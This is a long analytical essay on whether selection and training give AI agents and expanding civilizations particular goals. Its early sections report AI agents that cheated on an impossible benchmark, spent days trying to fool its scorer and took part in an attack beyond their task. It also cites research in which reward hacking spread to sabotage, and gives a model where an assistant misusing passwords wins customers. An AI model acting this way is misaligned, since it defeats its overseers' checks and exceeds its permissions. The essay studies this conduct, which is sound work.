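The best evidence that the agents cared about scoring is that they tried to get past a check that did not exist. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. As METR understands it, they could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly inferred that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. A habit of producing correct flags would not easily explain this, because they already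 had the flags. Their behaviour depended on how they believed the scorer would judge them.

The agents also seemed much more focused on fooling the scorer than on fooling people. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by humans, although the agents often considered how to get around automatic security checks.

But many of these agents did not behave as if they cared only about their own scores. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Some risked their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to give the others information about the scorer. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant to do this, but then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed that the scorer would reject its work because it had already seen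 a calculated flag, so it had little to lose, but this does not explain why it wanted to help. Its willingness to end its run is also some evidence that survival was not among its strongest final goals.

Human writing may explain more of this. The agents called one another peers, described helping as altruistic, and in one case thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery to themselves. People write about teams in much the same way. On Boudry's view of language models, an agent placed among hundreds of excited hackers might continue the story. This explains the cooperation and excitement better than score-seeking does. It explains less clearly why a story about hackers would centre on a benchmark's scorer, so both explanations are probably needed.

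The agents' inherited morals had less effect. Many recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset. Most carried on, and one gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents' behavior during this long and frustrating task fit poorly with Heylighen's argument that a language model will by default give ethical answers because its training texts make unethical continuations so improbable. That argument may still hold for a question in a chat window.

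We can conclude from this incident that many of these agents cared about scoring in this situation, but not how often training on scores produces such agents. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely. An agent's stated reasoning may also misrepresent what caused its behaviour, and Heylighen cites evidence that language models invent plausible explanations for what they do. More importantly, METR studied only agents that had used the message board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so the data would omit any that gave up honestly on an impossible task without finding the board. METR also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

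Experimenters could test this more directly by giving agents an impossible task, convincing some of them that nobody will score it, and seeing whether those agents still cheat. If they stop, they were probably cheating for the score. If they continue, they may be cheating out of habit or because they want to be able to say they finished.

A controlled experiment at Anthropic suggests that the reward alone doesn't determine which goals an agent acquires. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learnt to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including attempts at sabotage. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learnt to cheat,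 but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

Both versions of the model earned rewards by cheating, so the difference must have come from what cheating meant in each case. One explanation is that, in human writing, people who cheat when it is forbidden often do other bad things, while people who are allowed to exploit a loophole are just playing a game. If so, a forecaster who knew only which behaviour the developer rewarded would have missed the most important fact about the model, which is how it had learnt to interpret that behaviour.

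### Natural selection or domestication?

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems will make them selfish, whatever individual developers intend. AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection, because there are many of them, they differ in how successful they are, and developers keep and copy the features of successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example among relatives or between partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances will apply between humans and far more capable AI systems, so he expects the most selfish and ruthless systems to spread. AI systems could also evolve very quickly, because copying software takes far less time than an animal takes to grow up.

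Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions for Darwinian evolution, but argue that their evolution is only marginally Darwinian. Animals inherit their traits mostly from their parents, with small variations, while AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, developers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. The more foresight guides the process, the less we can infer about AI systems from what blind selection does to animals.

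Boudry and Friederich prefer to compare AI development with domestication. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but people decide which dogs breed and have often chosen friendly ones. Competition can be fierce without rewarding aggression, as at a dog show. Competition between AI companies should produce obedient and helpful systems if developers, customers and regulators all want them.

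Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have since criticized this comparison in a paper that Boudry discusses. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, where selection emerges without human control. Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a contained example of an ecosystem. Parasites have evolved in it, as have parasites that live on other parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

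Müller and colleagues object that we breed animals mostly for traits that don't affect our ability to control them, such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, but select AI systems for intelligence, which our control over animals depends on. Boudry answers that developers have spent decades selecting chess computers for greater ability, and that these are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. This shows that ability in one domain doesn't bring a desire for dominance. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it has no opportunity to evade control, whereas agents that can write code and use the internet do, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

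They also object that no single breeder is in charge. Even if a company selects its models for docility, platforms may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but by many breeders, whose different aims are more likely to produce variety than a single selfish type. He compares harmful products of this kind to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

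This reply is good if we want to know whom to blame, but to predict what the systems will be like, we need to know which traits the selectors reward, including traits they don't notice. Suppose two assistants start with equal numbers of customers. One always keeps to its permissions and finishes 80 out of 100 tasks. The other sometimes uses passwords that it shouldn't, and finishes 85. If customers see only the finished tasks, and each assistant's customer base is multiplied each month by a factor proportional to the number of tasks it finishes, the second assistant gains on the first by a factor of 85/80 = 1.0625 a month. After ten months it has 1.83 times as many customers as the first, or about 65% of the market. The customers have selected for an assistant that misuses passwords, although none of them wanted one.

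If the misuse becomes public after ten months and half of the second assistant's customers leave, that assistant will have only 0.92 customers for every one the first assistant has, and the more careful product will be ahead. So the market can favour either trait, depending on how often customers find out about misuse. Boudry and Friederich are right that competition need not favour selfishness, but people can domesticate AI systems only by selecting on traits they can see.

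Both sides agree that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision, blind selection will favour those that are best at spreading and hardest to remove. Boudry thinks this will probably happen at some point, by accident or through malice. Müller and colleagues warn that any incomplete attempt to remove such systems will select for resistance, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software rather than a catastrophe.

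Even then, feral AI systems might keep some of the docility that developers had selected for. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because people bred their ancestors. How long selection took to remove this docility from AI systems would depend on how quickly they copied themselves and how much their docility held them back.

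People also disagree about which route to selfishness in AI deserves more attention. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds it strange that people who worry about AI pay so little attention to natural selection, which we know can produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and rely instead on instrumental convergence, which rests on contested assumptions. He has a point about the evidence, but blind selection needs many generations of unsupervised copying, whereas a single agent can notice during one task that more access would help it.

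### Is human evolution a fair model of training?

Human evolution is important in arguments about AI because it is our only example of a process that produced highly intelligent agents by rewarding performance. Evolution gave us proxy goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give artificial agents proxy goals too, in ways their developers can't foresee.

Heylighen accepts part of the analogy between evolution and training. He uses Donald Campbell's term *vicarious selector* for a mechanism inside an organism that selects among its actions before natural selection does. For example, an animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects it without having to die of poisoning. Reinforcement learning is a faster version of the same process, because it strengthens successful responses and weakens unsuccessful ones without killing anything. But he argues that evolution and training select for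 different things. Organisms have to maintain themselves by finding food and avoiding damage, and all their values grew out of that need. A language model doesn't have to find its own electricity, and would do nothing to restore the supply if it failed. Heylighen concludes that such systems have only "acquired preferences" and lack any drive to survive or dominate.

He gives a good reason not to expect artificial agents to share the particular desires of animals. Evolution made us crave food and want high status for its own sake, but that gives us no grounds for predicting that a language model will. His argument is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose case requires only that training produce some goal other than the intended one. Acquired preferences can also be strong enough to cause harm, and nothing in METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face suggests that the agents were trying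 to secure their electricity supply.

Our ancestors could not have wanted to spread their genes, because they didn't know genes existed. That is one reason humans have proxy goals, and it doesn't apply to a language model, which can have a concept of its training objective and can learn from a published paper how its developers might score it. This makes an artificial agent more likely to pursue the score itself than an animal is to pursue fitness. But the agent can also understand what its developers wanted, and we can't tell which concept will guide its behaviour just from knowing that it has both.

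Developers can also examine a model during training, notice an unwanted goal, and change the tasks or the instructions, as Anthropic's researchers did when they presented cheating as acceptable. Natural selection can't anticipate problems, so it didn't correct the taste for sugar before it became harmful. But developers have to notice the problem in time, and a model's behavior won't reveal an unintended goal if it leads to the same actions as the intended one throughout training.

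Heylighen argues, more ambitiously, that the single-minded agents Yudkowsky and Soares fear could not pursue their goals effectively. To put one goal above everything else, he says, an agent would have to evaluate every sequence of actions that might lead to it. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, which is more than any computer could examine. The real world has far more. He concludes that intelligent agents need many values to tell them what is relevant, and that an agent obsessed with paperclips would never manage to list the obstacles in its way, let alone remove them.

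The numbers are right, but they only rule out finding the best possible plan by exhaustive search. A chess program examines a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, using rough estimates to choose which ones, and it beats every human player even though its only goal is to win. The agents in the ExploitGym tests similarly dealt with each obstacle to a passing score as they came to it, without listing them all first.

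## Selection among expanding civilizations

Even if people keep artificial agents on Earth docile, selection could start again, on a much larger scale, once agents of any kind begin to settle other stars. Suppose a thousand civilizations arise far apart, and all but one settle only a hundred nearby stars each. The exception expands at half the speed of light for a billion years. It then holds a sphere 500 million light years in radius, containing about a million galaxies, while the other 999 together hold fewer than 100,000 stars.

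If only one civilization in a thousand expands widely, we could ignore it when predicting what a typical civilization wants, but its goals would largely determine what happens in most of the occupied space. Small differences in speed matter too, because volume grows with the cube of the radius. A civilization that expands twice as fast for the same time gets eight times as much space. So if some values lead to faster or longer expansion than others, we should expect agents with those values to hold most of the occupied space.

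### Life at the frontier

Some selection arguments about civilizations do not favour expansion. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilizations that give up material growth will survive the limits of their home systems. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves with their own weapons before they can settle much of the galaxy. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) thought astronomers relied too much on intuition about societies, and built an economic model of colonization instead.

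In this model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there, and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that colonies are free to act on them. He also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first keeps it.

Suppose one line of colonists stays at each oasis for 100 years and then launches 100 seeds. One seed in 20 survives the flight, so each colony founds five more. The next oasis is 10 light years away, and the flight takes 20 years at half the speed of light, so this line advances 10 light years every 120 years. A second line stays for 60 years, when it can launch only 20 seeds, and each colony founds one more on average. But it advances 10 light years every 80 years. By the time the first line has gone 1,000 light years, the second has gone 1,500 and taken the best oases on the way.

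Hanson finds that, in general, each seed that lands at a stable leading edge produces on average one seed that lands at the next oasis. If it produced more, some colonists could trade the surplus for speed and pull ahead. Tough seeds are also extremely valuable there. In his model, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

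Most of the colonized universe will eventually be far behind the frontier, so Hanson also considers the colonists who stay behind. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they will hurry to catch up and ignore resources that take a long time to exploit, such as most of a star's light. A wave of colonists could therefore have passed through our part of the galaxy and left it looking almost untouched. Hanson lists some traces to look for, including a visible distant frontier, rubbish, and a shortage of whatever supports fast growth. He admits that slower colonists with different preferences might follow the first wave. A second wave from the same origin at 79% of the speed would reach about half the volume that the first wave reaches, since 0.79³ ≈ 0.49.

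Hanson predicts that colonists at the frontier will "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". His model supports a prediction about how they behave there, but it supports this claim about their values only if colonists with other values could not have behaved the same way. The picture of stragglers who ignore starlight depends on the same condition.

### The grabby aliens model

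*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a later model in which grabby civilizations appear at random places, expand at the same constant speed in every direction, and stop when they meet one another. The model leaves out colonies and seeds and has only three parameters, each of which comes from a different kind of evidence.

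| Parameter | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time | The timing of major events in Earth's history |
| How often grabby civilizations arise overall | Our own date, taken as typical of the dates at which they arise |
| How fast they expand | The absence of visible alien regions in our sky |

The first parameter depends on *hard steps*, which are evolutionary steps that usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If life must pass n hard steps, its chance of finishing by time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. On the few planets where life succeeds in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, whatever their difficulty. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so n hard steps would leave gaps of about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. The 1.1 billion habitable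 years that remain suggest about four steps, and the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use n = 6 as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

These numbers make humanity look surprisingly early. Many small stars will last for trillions of years, and if their planets are habitable, the power law implies that nearly all civilizations should arise long after ours. Hanson and colleagues propose that civilizations face a deadline for arising. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent others from arising, then every civilization that arises in unoccupied space has to do so early.

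We see no grabby civilizations, and Hanson and colleagues conclude from this that any that exist expand very fast. A slower civilization would be visible for longer before it reached us. Suppose one starts a billion light years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. If it expands at half the speed of light, we can see it coming for a billion years before it arrives. At 90% of the speed of light, we can see it for only about 110 million years.

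"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations, meaning those that keep expanding, already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. It also estimates that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The paper argues that unless a quiet civilization's chance of becoming grabby is below about one in 10,000, we shouldn't expect our galaxy ever to have had even one other quiet civilization.

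The model does not explain why a civilization would expand. Hanson and colleagues point out that species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory whenever they could, and that "individual motives are mostly irrelevant" to this kind of selection. Competition should also push expanding civilizations towards the same maximum speed. If so, we could use the model to predict when we will meet aliens without knowing whether they expand to build temples or to collect hydrogen.

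### Values that slow expansion

Buhler has tried to infer values from expansion. His *Grabby Values Selection Thesis* is that some values favor expansion more than others, so, all else equal, we should expect those values to be more common among the civilizations that hold the most space. For example, agents who value spreading for its own sake will probably spread more than agents who would hate to be responsible for polluting space.

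Buhler distinguishes two kinds of selection. Within a civilization, the agents whose values best suit survival, copying and expansion come to control more of its resources. Between civilizations, those with the most expansive values get more territory. He expects selection within civilizations to be much stronger if values remain free to change, because there is more variation to select from. Advanced AI could also speed it up. He borrows Hanson's idea that we live in a "dream time", when people are free to value almost anything, and agents in a race for space might not have that freedom.

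Buhler considers the thesis trivially true and is unsure how much it matters. If it matters a lot, he thinks we should expect the most powerful civilizations not to care much about suffering, because such concern slows expansion. In a discussion of his post, he imagined a civilization of "pure grabbers", who want to expand, and "safe grabbers", who want to expand only if it is safe. In a race between the two groups, the pure grabbers should win. If the safe grabbers instead join the others' project to make it safer, they slow it down, and those who insist on safety are gradually removed. A reader suggested a starker case, in which a civilization can complete its technology only by running programs that suffer, so any civilization that refused would fall behind.

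How much a civilization loses by waiting depends on who else is expanding. Suppose one waits 10 million years, about 2,000 times as long as recorded history, to make sure its probes won't cause suffering, and then expands at a constant speed for the rest of a billion-year period. In static space with no competitors, it reaches 99% of the radius it would have reached without waiting, and 0.99³ ≈ 97% of the volume.

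A civilization that delays expansion loses little to a competitor that starts a billion light years away with equally fast probes. If both start at the same time and expand at nearly the speed of light, they meet 500 million light years from each home. If one starts 10 million years late, they meet 495 million light years from its home. But if the competitor is a faction in the same solar system, it can reach every other star first, leaving the faction that waited with nothing outside that system. Delay therefore matters most within a civilization, where Buhler expects the strongest selection.

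### Patient altruists

In 2012, Carl Shulman described how agents with very different values could expand equally fast. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people who live rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed if they wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies available.

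The Eudaimonians only need to add instructions to their probes about what to do later. A probe already has to carry star maps and a vast library of technology, so Shulman estimates that the extra instructions might increase its stored data by one part in a billion and slow it down by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travel 10 billion light years, which would matter less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

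A handicap this small would barely affect how much territory the slower civilization gets, but a larger one could. Suppose two civilizations start 10 light years apart and neither can block the other's probes. If one is 1% slower, it arrives first only within a ball about 500 light years in radius, and the faster civilization takes everything else. If it is slower by one part in a trillion, the ball's radius is about 5 trillion light years. That is far beyond the reach of any probe launched now. Such a probe could get to places at most about 15 billion light years away, measured by today's distances, because the universe's expansion carries more distant galaxies away too quickly.

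Shulman gives two further reasons why selection might be weak. Computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so values need not drift as genes do. Using up resources to expand faster also makes less sense as space fills up, because there are fewer places left to claim.

Paul Christiano has called a more general version of this idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, groups can copy any strategy that helps another group gain influence, so a group that starts with 10% of the resources can expect to keep about 10% of the influence, whatever it values. If the assumption holds, selection constrains how agents behave while competing for influence much more than it constrains what they want to do with it.

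Copying a strategy takes foresight and self-control, as a commenter on Shulman's post pointed out, though these traits may be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person. The plan also requires that the Eudaimonians can keep what they claim without spending everything on defence, which would leave nothing for happy lives. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) assumes that claimed resources are safe, because an owner could destroy them rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a loss.

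A more serious exception is that some agents may object to the strategy itself. The Eudaimonians can create happiness later, but an agent that wants to prevent suffering would object to a method that causes suffering immediately. For example, the programs that control the probes might suffer. Shulman expects this suffering to be a small part of the total, because most of a probe is fuel, shielding and machinery, with little room for computation. If Shulman is wrong, Buhler's argument is stronger.

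An agent that hates suffering may still have a reason to expand quickly. Suppose settling a galaxy would cause one unit of suffering if the agent did it and ten if a careless competitor did. Settling it first prevents nine units if the competitor would otherwise take it, but adds one if nobody else would. So concern about suffering should slow down a civilization that believes it is alone but may speed up one that expects competitors. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes a similar motive, expanding to deny resources to rivals or to one's own splinter groups.

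### Where the selection stops

Selection for speed has less to work on once everyone is moving almost as fast as physics allows. Sandberg calculates how speed depends on resources for a group that can turn matter into energy perfectly. If it makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to power them, the probes can travel at

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. With f = 0.6, they travel at 80% of the speed of light. With f = 0.28, the group can launch fewer than half as many, but at 96%. Halving the number once more raises the speed only to 99%. Collisions with dust, heating by interstellar gas and the need to brake on arrival may set a lower limit.

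When probes travel below the maximum possible speed, the richer of two groups that start together can claim every destination by sending slightly faster probes. Once both groups' probes reach that maximum, extra wealth can't make them any faster. Selection then depends on what happened before launch, such as how each group became rich, and doesn't favour any group over others whose probes are equally fast.

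A shared limit also changes the value of waiting. Sandberg notes that it pays to wait d years for a faster probe if

d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂),

where L is the distance in light years and v₁ and v₂ are the old and new speeds as fractions of the speed of light. For a destination a billion light years away, improving from 98% to 99% of the speed of light is worth a wait of about 10.3 million years. A civilization that spent 10 million years on moral philosophy could therefore arrive ahead of one that left immediately, provided that it also improved its engines. The advantage disappears if the others improve theirs on the way, or if there is nothing left to improve.

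Selection is also weak if there are few rounds. Suppose half of all civilizations have values that win them 3% more space than the others. After one round, the civilizations with those values hold 50.7% of the space. If descendants inherited their ancestors' values and the same advantage applied in each of a thousand generations, the ratio of their space to the others' would grow by a factor of about 7 trillion. Selection between civilizations resembles the single round, because they claim space once and don't have offspring that compete again. Only selection within a civilization can build up over many generations.

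The number of generations depends on how colonists travel. A lineage that covers a billion light years in hops of 10 light years goes through 100 million generations, which is plenty for selection to act on. But in *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a civilization could send probes from one solar system to every galaxy it can reach. Each probe would then make copies to settle the stars of its galaxy. This takes two or three generations, or a few more if the copies spread in stages.

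The first plan may not be the better one for a civilization that wants to go far. A coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes as the universe expands, so it helps to stop and accelerate again. In calculations Sandberg reports, a probe that starts at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years, and so can reach about six times the volume. Stopping more often adds very little. Even a civilization that makes these stops goes through only a handful of generations on the way.

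Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the character of our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can use selection to predict what animals are like because coordination in nature is only local. Genes cooperate within a body, and animals within a group, but on larger scales they compete. If a single power controlled every launch from our solar system, competition among its own colonists would never begin, and we would have to ask what that power wanted. It might still have neighbours, but Wei Dai suggested in 1998 that pressure from neighbours would apply only at a region's borders and might leave the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay that way for long, but agreed that somebody would need to build a model to find out.

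*Lock-in*, a state in which an agent or civilization fixes its values so firmly that selection no longer changes them, can occur without a single dominant power. Ten thousand rival factions could each fix their values before launching anything, then send probes with error-correcting codes to preserve those values. They would still compete for stars, but no faction's values would change to suit the competition. Buhler recognizes that early lock-in would leave only selection between civilizations. Most of space would then be filled with the values of whichever people or machines happened to be in control when lock-in occurred, and we would need to know who they were to predict those values.

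### The founders

In 2025 Maxime Riché reviewed the filters that determine who founds a spacefaring civilization. He was interested in the smallest group whose characteristics would give 80% of the predictive power of the whole civilization's characteristics. He suggested that on Earth this group might be the ten people with the most influence over AI, or the top ten thousand if control is less concentrated.

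Riché argues that these founders are the winners of a long series of races, some of which leave almost nothing for the runners-up. The races begin with chemistry. If life based on carbon and water tends to produce civilizations a billion years before its competitors, its descendants will take most of the space. Later races select suitable planets, then the first species able to dominate its planet, then regions where farming, industry and trade are easy, then countries, then companies. In the last race, individuals compete for influence over the first superintelligent AI systems. Other filters remove civilizations that destroy themselves in wars, exhaust their resources or lose the ability to do science.

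He also expects some values to converge. Any species that undertakes large projects has to deal with members who take the benefits without contributing, so it probably develops norms against cheating. Any species whose members delegate work has a use for honesty and accountability.

Such races could greatly narrow the range of founders, but it is less clear how much they narrow the range of values. Each race rewards getting somewhere first, which people can do for money or out of patriotism, curiosity or fear of a rival. The later races also closely resemble human history. Riché's sketch of the likely winners, which he calls speculative, includes a scientific mindset, a rich technology hub and a prestigious education. We have only one example of a species running these races, and we don't know whether companies would have a counterpart in, say, a species whose workers are all sisters.

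Riché acknowledges that the review makes only the case for similarity. His conclusion also rests partly on what he sees as our poor understanding of the link between founders and their distant descendants. Without strong evidence that humanity is abnormal, he would expect human-descended civilizations to produce as much value as alien ones, on average. This may be a reasonable starting point, but it isn't evidence that aliens resemble us.

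The value of preventing extinction depends partly on the share of space that other civilizations would take if humanity didn't settle it. Riché estimates that this share is at least 84%, while Finnveden estimates two thirds. If it is exactly 84%, the earlier formula gives the fraction of value lost as 0.16 + 0.84 · (1 − w), where w is the value of space settled by aliens relative to the same space settled by us. The loss is 16% if aliens would use space as well as we would, and 58% if they would use it half as well.

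AI could undo much of this filtering. Will Aldred, commenting on Buhler's thesis, expected some spacefaring civilizations to consist of AI systems whose values differ from those of their biological creators. He thought these values would be closer to a random draw than values shaped by natural selection and cultural evolution. They may still be far from random, since training also makes some goals much more likely than others, but the biological creators' characteristics would be a poor guide to what such a civilization wants.

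### Dealings between powerful civilizations

Expansion ends when civilizations meet, and they then have to find a way to coexist. Bostrom uses the term *cosmic host* for an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. Its members could include superintelligences that humans create, in which case our decisions would affect whether a host exists and what it wants.

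*What can we say about the cosmic host* considers how such civilizations might come to share norms. It counts a rule as a norm only if several parties follow it because they expect the others to, and treats a rule imposed by a stronger party as domination. Civilizations in contact might negotiate, but messages take so long to cross space that many dealings would be one-off, and neither side could easily check what the other did deep inside its territory. They might therefore agree only about conduct at the border. Civilizations that never meet might still coordinate in the way Oesterheld proposed, although this becomes harder the less alike they are.

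The post also suggests norms that could suit many kinds of mind, including keeping accurate beliefs, avoiding irreversible decisions, and giving priority to preventing extreme suffering. These norms are for agents that reflect on their values and want to cooperate, while Buhler's expectation that powerful civilizations won't care much about suffering is about agents that have outcompeted others. The priority on preventing suffering therefore seems to conflict with Buhler's expectation only for agents in both groups, and we don't know how many there are.

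We also don't know that powerful civilizations will keep expanding. Some might hide because they fear their neighbours. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have proposed that others might sleep for billions of years, until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. A sleeping civilization could still hold an enormous region and keep others out, so it might satisfy most of the definition of a grabby civilization while barely interacting with its neighbours.

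### Are we early because of grabby aliens?

The philosophers Simon Friederich and Sylvia Wenmackers replied to Hanson and colleagues in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, arguing that our early arrival does not make the grabby scenario probable. They compare Hanson and colleagues' reasoning to the Doomsday argument, according to which we should expect humanity to end fairly soon, because we would be surprisingly early humans if trillions more were still to come.

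Suppose 1,000 young civilizations ever arise if the grabby scenario is true, and a million if it is false. Suppose we then learn that ours is among the first 1,000. This is certain if the scenario is true and has a probability of one in 1,000 if it is false, so the evidence favours the scenario by a factor of 1,000. But if the odds beforehand were a million to one against the scenario, they are still 1,000 to one against it.

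Friederich and Wenmackers think we have no good way to set those initial odds. We would have to imagine knowing which stars have habitable planets, and for how long, without knowing when we live. Nobody has been in that position, so it is hard to say what someone in it could reasonably believe.

They also argue that the same reasoning can be turned against the grabby scenario. The calculation above assumed that we belong to a young civilization. Without that assumption, we also have to count the inhabitants of grabby civilizations, who would be far more numerous and live much later. Suppose they outnumber the inhabitants of young civilizations by a million to one. In the grabby scenario, the chance of finding ourselves in a young civilization is then about one in a million. In the other scenario, the chance of being in one of the first 1,000 civilizations is still one in 1,000, so the evidence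 now favours that scenario by a factor of 1,000.

Hanson and colleagues could answer that we should compare ourselves only with civilizations that, like us, see no sign of others. Friederich and Wenmackers would reply that this choice needs a justification, since the result depends on it. They are right that our early appearance alone can't establish the grabby scenario. That doesn't make the scenario false, and an expanding civilization would still take most of the space within its reach, whether or not it explained why we appeared when we did.

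Friederich and Wenmackers also object that the scenario combines five assumptions: dominant civilizations must be fast, long-lasting and visible, they must prevent others from arising, and their origins must follow a power law. If each assumption had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only about 3%. Friederich and Wenmackers grant that any model precise enough to simulate is made less probable by its assumptions in this way. They also grant that a merely difficult obstacle to expansion doesn't refute the model, because a few civilizations would overcome it and dominate. Only an obstacle that stops every civilization, such as the physical impossibility of travel between galaxies, would prevent expansion altogether.

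The assumption that expanding civilizations would be visible looks the most doubtful. Fast expansion may require a lot of energy, which civilizations might collect by building enormous, visible structures around stars. Friederich and Wenmackers answer that such structures take time to build, which could slow a civilization down, and that small probes might get enough nuclear fuel from planets and their atmospheres. A civilization might also be visible because it expands to transform everything it reaches, but it might equally expand out of curiosity or to detect threats early.

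Selection could even favour quiet expansion. A civilization that wants to keep expanding after it meets others may do better if it can share space with them. Large alterations could make a region useless to its neighbours, reveal its resources, or look like preparation for war. Quiet expanders might also allow new civilizations to arise among them. Their expansion would then set no deadline for new civilizations to appear, so a deadline could not explain why we are early. Friederich and Wenmackers describe all this as speculation and recommend humility about what dominant civilizations will be like.

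Hanson and colleagues had considered a milder version of this possibility. If alien regions differ only subtly from the rest of the sky, we may have overlooked them, and we can no longer infer that aliens expand quickly from the fact that we haven't seen any. Astronomers might then find the borders of those regions, which would appear as long circular arcs. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) goes further and questions whether expansion by machines needs to be visible at all. On this view, our observations suggest that civilizations that transform whole galaxies are rare or absent, but don't rule out machines that expand quietly. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have suggested searching photographs of the Moon for alien artefacts, since even one piece of non-human technology would show that aliens or their machines had been there.

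## How much confidence the inference can carry

Nobody has yet found such an artefact, so predictions about aliens still depend on assumptions about how they came to exist. Suppose we know only that something is mining asteroids around another star. Someone predicts that the miner values its kin, because its ancestors evolved by natural selection and those that helped relatives left more descendants. The prediction needs six assumptions:

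1. *The agent came from the assumed process.* This fails if engineers built the miner and it never had any relatives.
2. *The pressure was strong and lasted long enough.* This fails if helping relatives made so little difference that luck decided whether the habit spread.
3. *Suitable variants existed.* This fails if no mutation ever enabled the ancestors to tell relatives from strangers.
4. *We have identified the function correctly.* This fails if the ancestors huddled in nests to keep warm, and we mistook this for care of relatives.
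5. *Present conditions resemble past ones.* This fails if the ancestors helped whoever shared their nest, and the miner now shares its nest with strangers.
6. *The function implies the goal.* This fails if the ancestors fed anything with a certain smell and cared about the smell rather than the relatives.

The first assumption is doubtful for any advanced agent. *Imagining the Alien* (Djorgovski, 2025) points out that biological evolution on Earth has already led to artificial intelligence, which develops much faster, and that the same may have happened elsewhere. Earlier sections dealt with the last two assumptions. We can put numbers on the second and third.

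### How long selection takes

Let p be the share of a population that has a favoured trait. The odds of having it are p/(1 − p). If individuals with the trait leave 1 + s times as many offspring as the others, the odds grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, so the logarithm of the odds grows by about s. The time it takes for the trait to go from a share of p₀ to a share of p₁ is therefore about

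t = (1/s) · [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

generations. If the trait starts in one individual in 1,000 and ends up in 99%, the log-odds rise from −6.9 to 4.6, a gain of 11.5. That takes about 1,150 generations if s is 1%, and about 115,000 if s is 0.01%. For a species with 25 years to a generation, these are about 29,000 years and 2.9 million years.

Advantages above 1% are extremely rare for changes to a single DNA letter in natural populations, according to Lynch and Ho (2020), *The Limits to Estimating Population-Genetic Parameters with Temporal Data*. People can create much stronger pressures. Kreiner (2025), *The genetic architecture and spatiotemporal dynamics of adaptation across human‐modified landscapes*, reports advantages of 5% to 35% for mutations that protect an American farm weed from herbicides. With those advantages, the same rise would take 33 to 230 generations.

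The ability to digest milk as an adult is a human example. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* estimates that the frequency of the gene variant responsible rose from 7.8% to 61% in 125 generations among the Toda of southern India, so its log-odds grew by about 0.023 per generation. The paper infers the starting figure from the share of Toda ancestry that came from herders of the Eurasian steppe.

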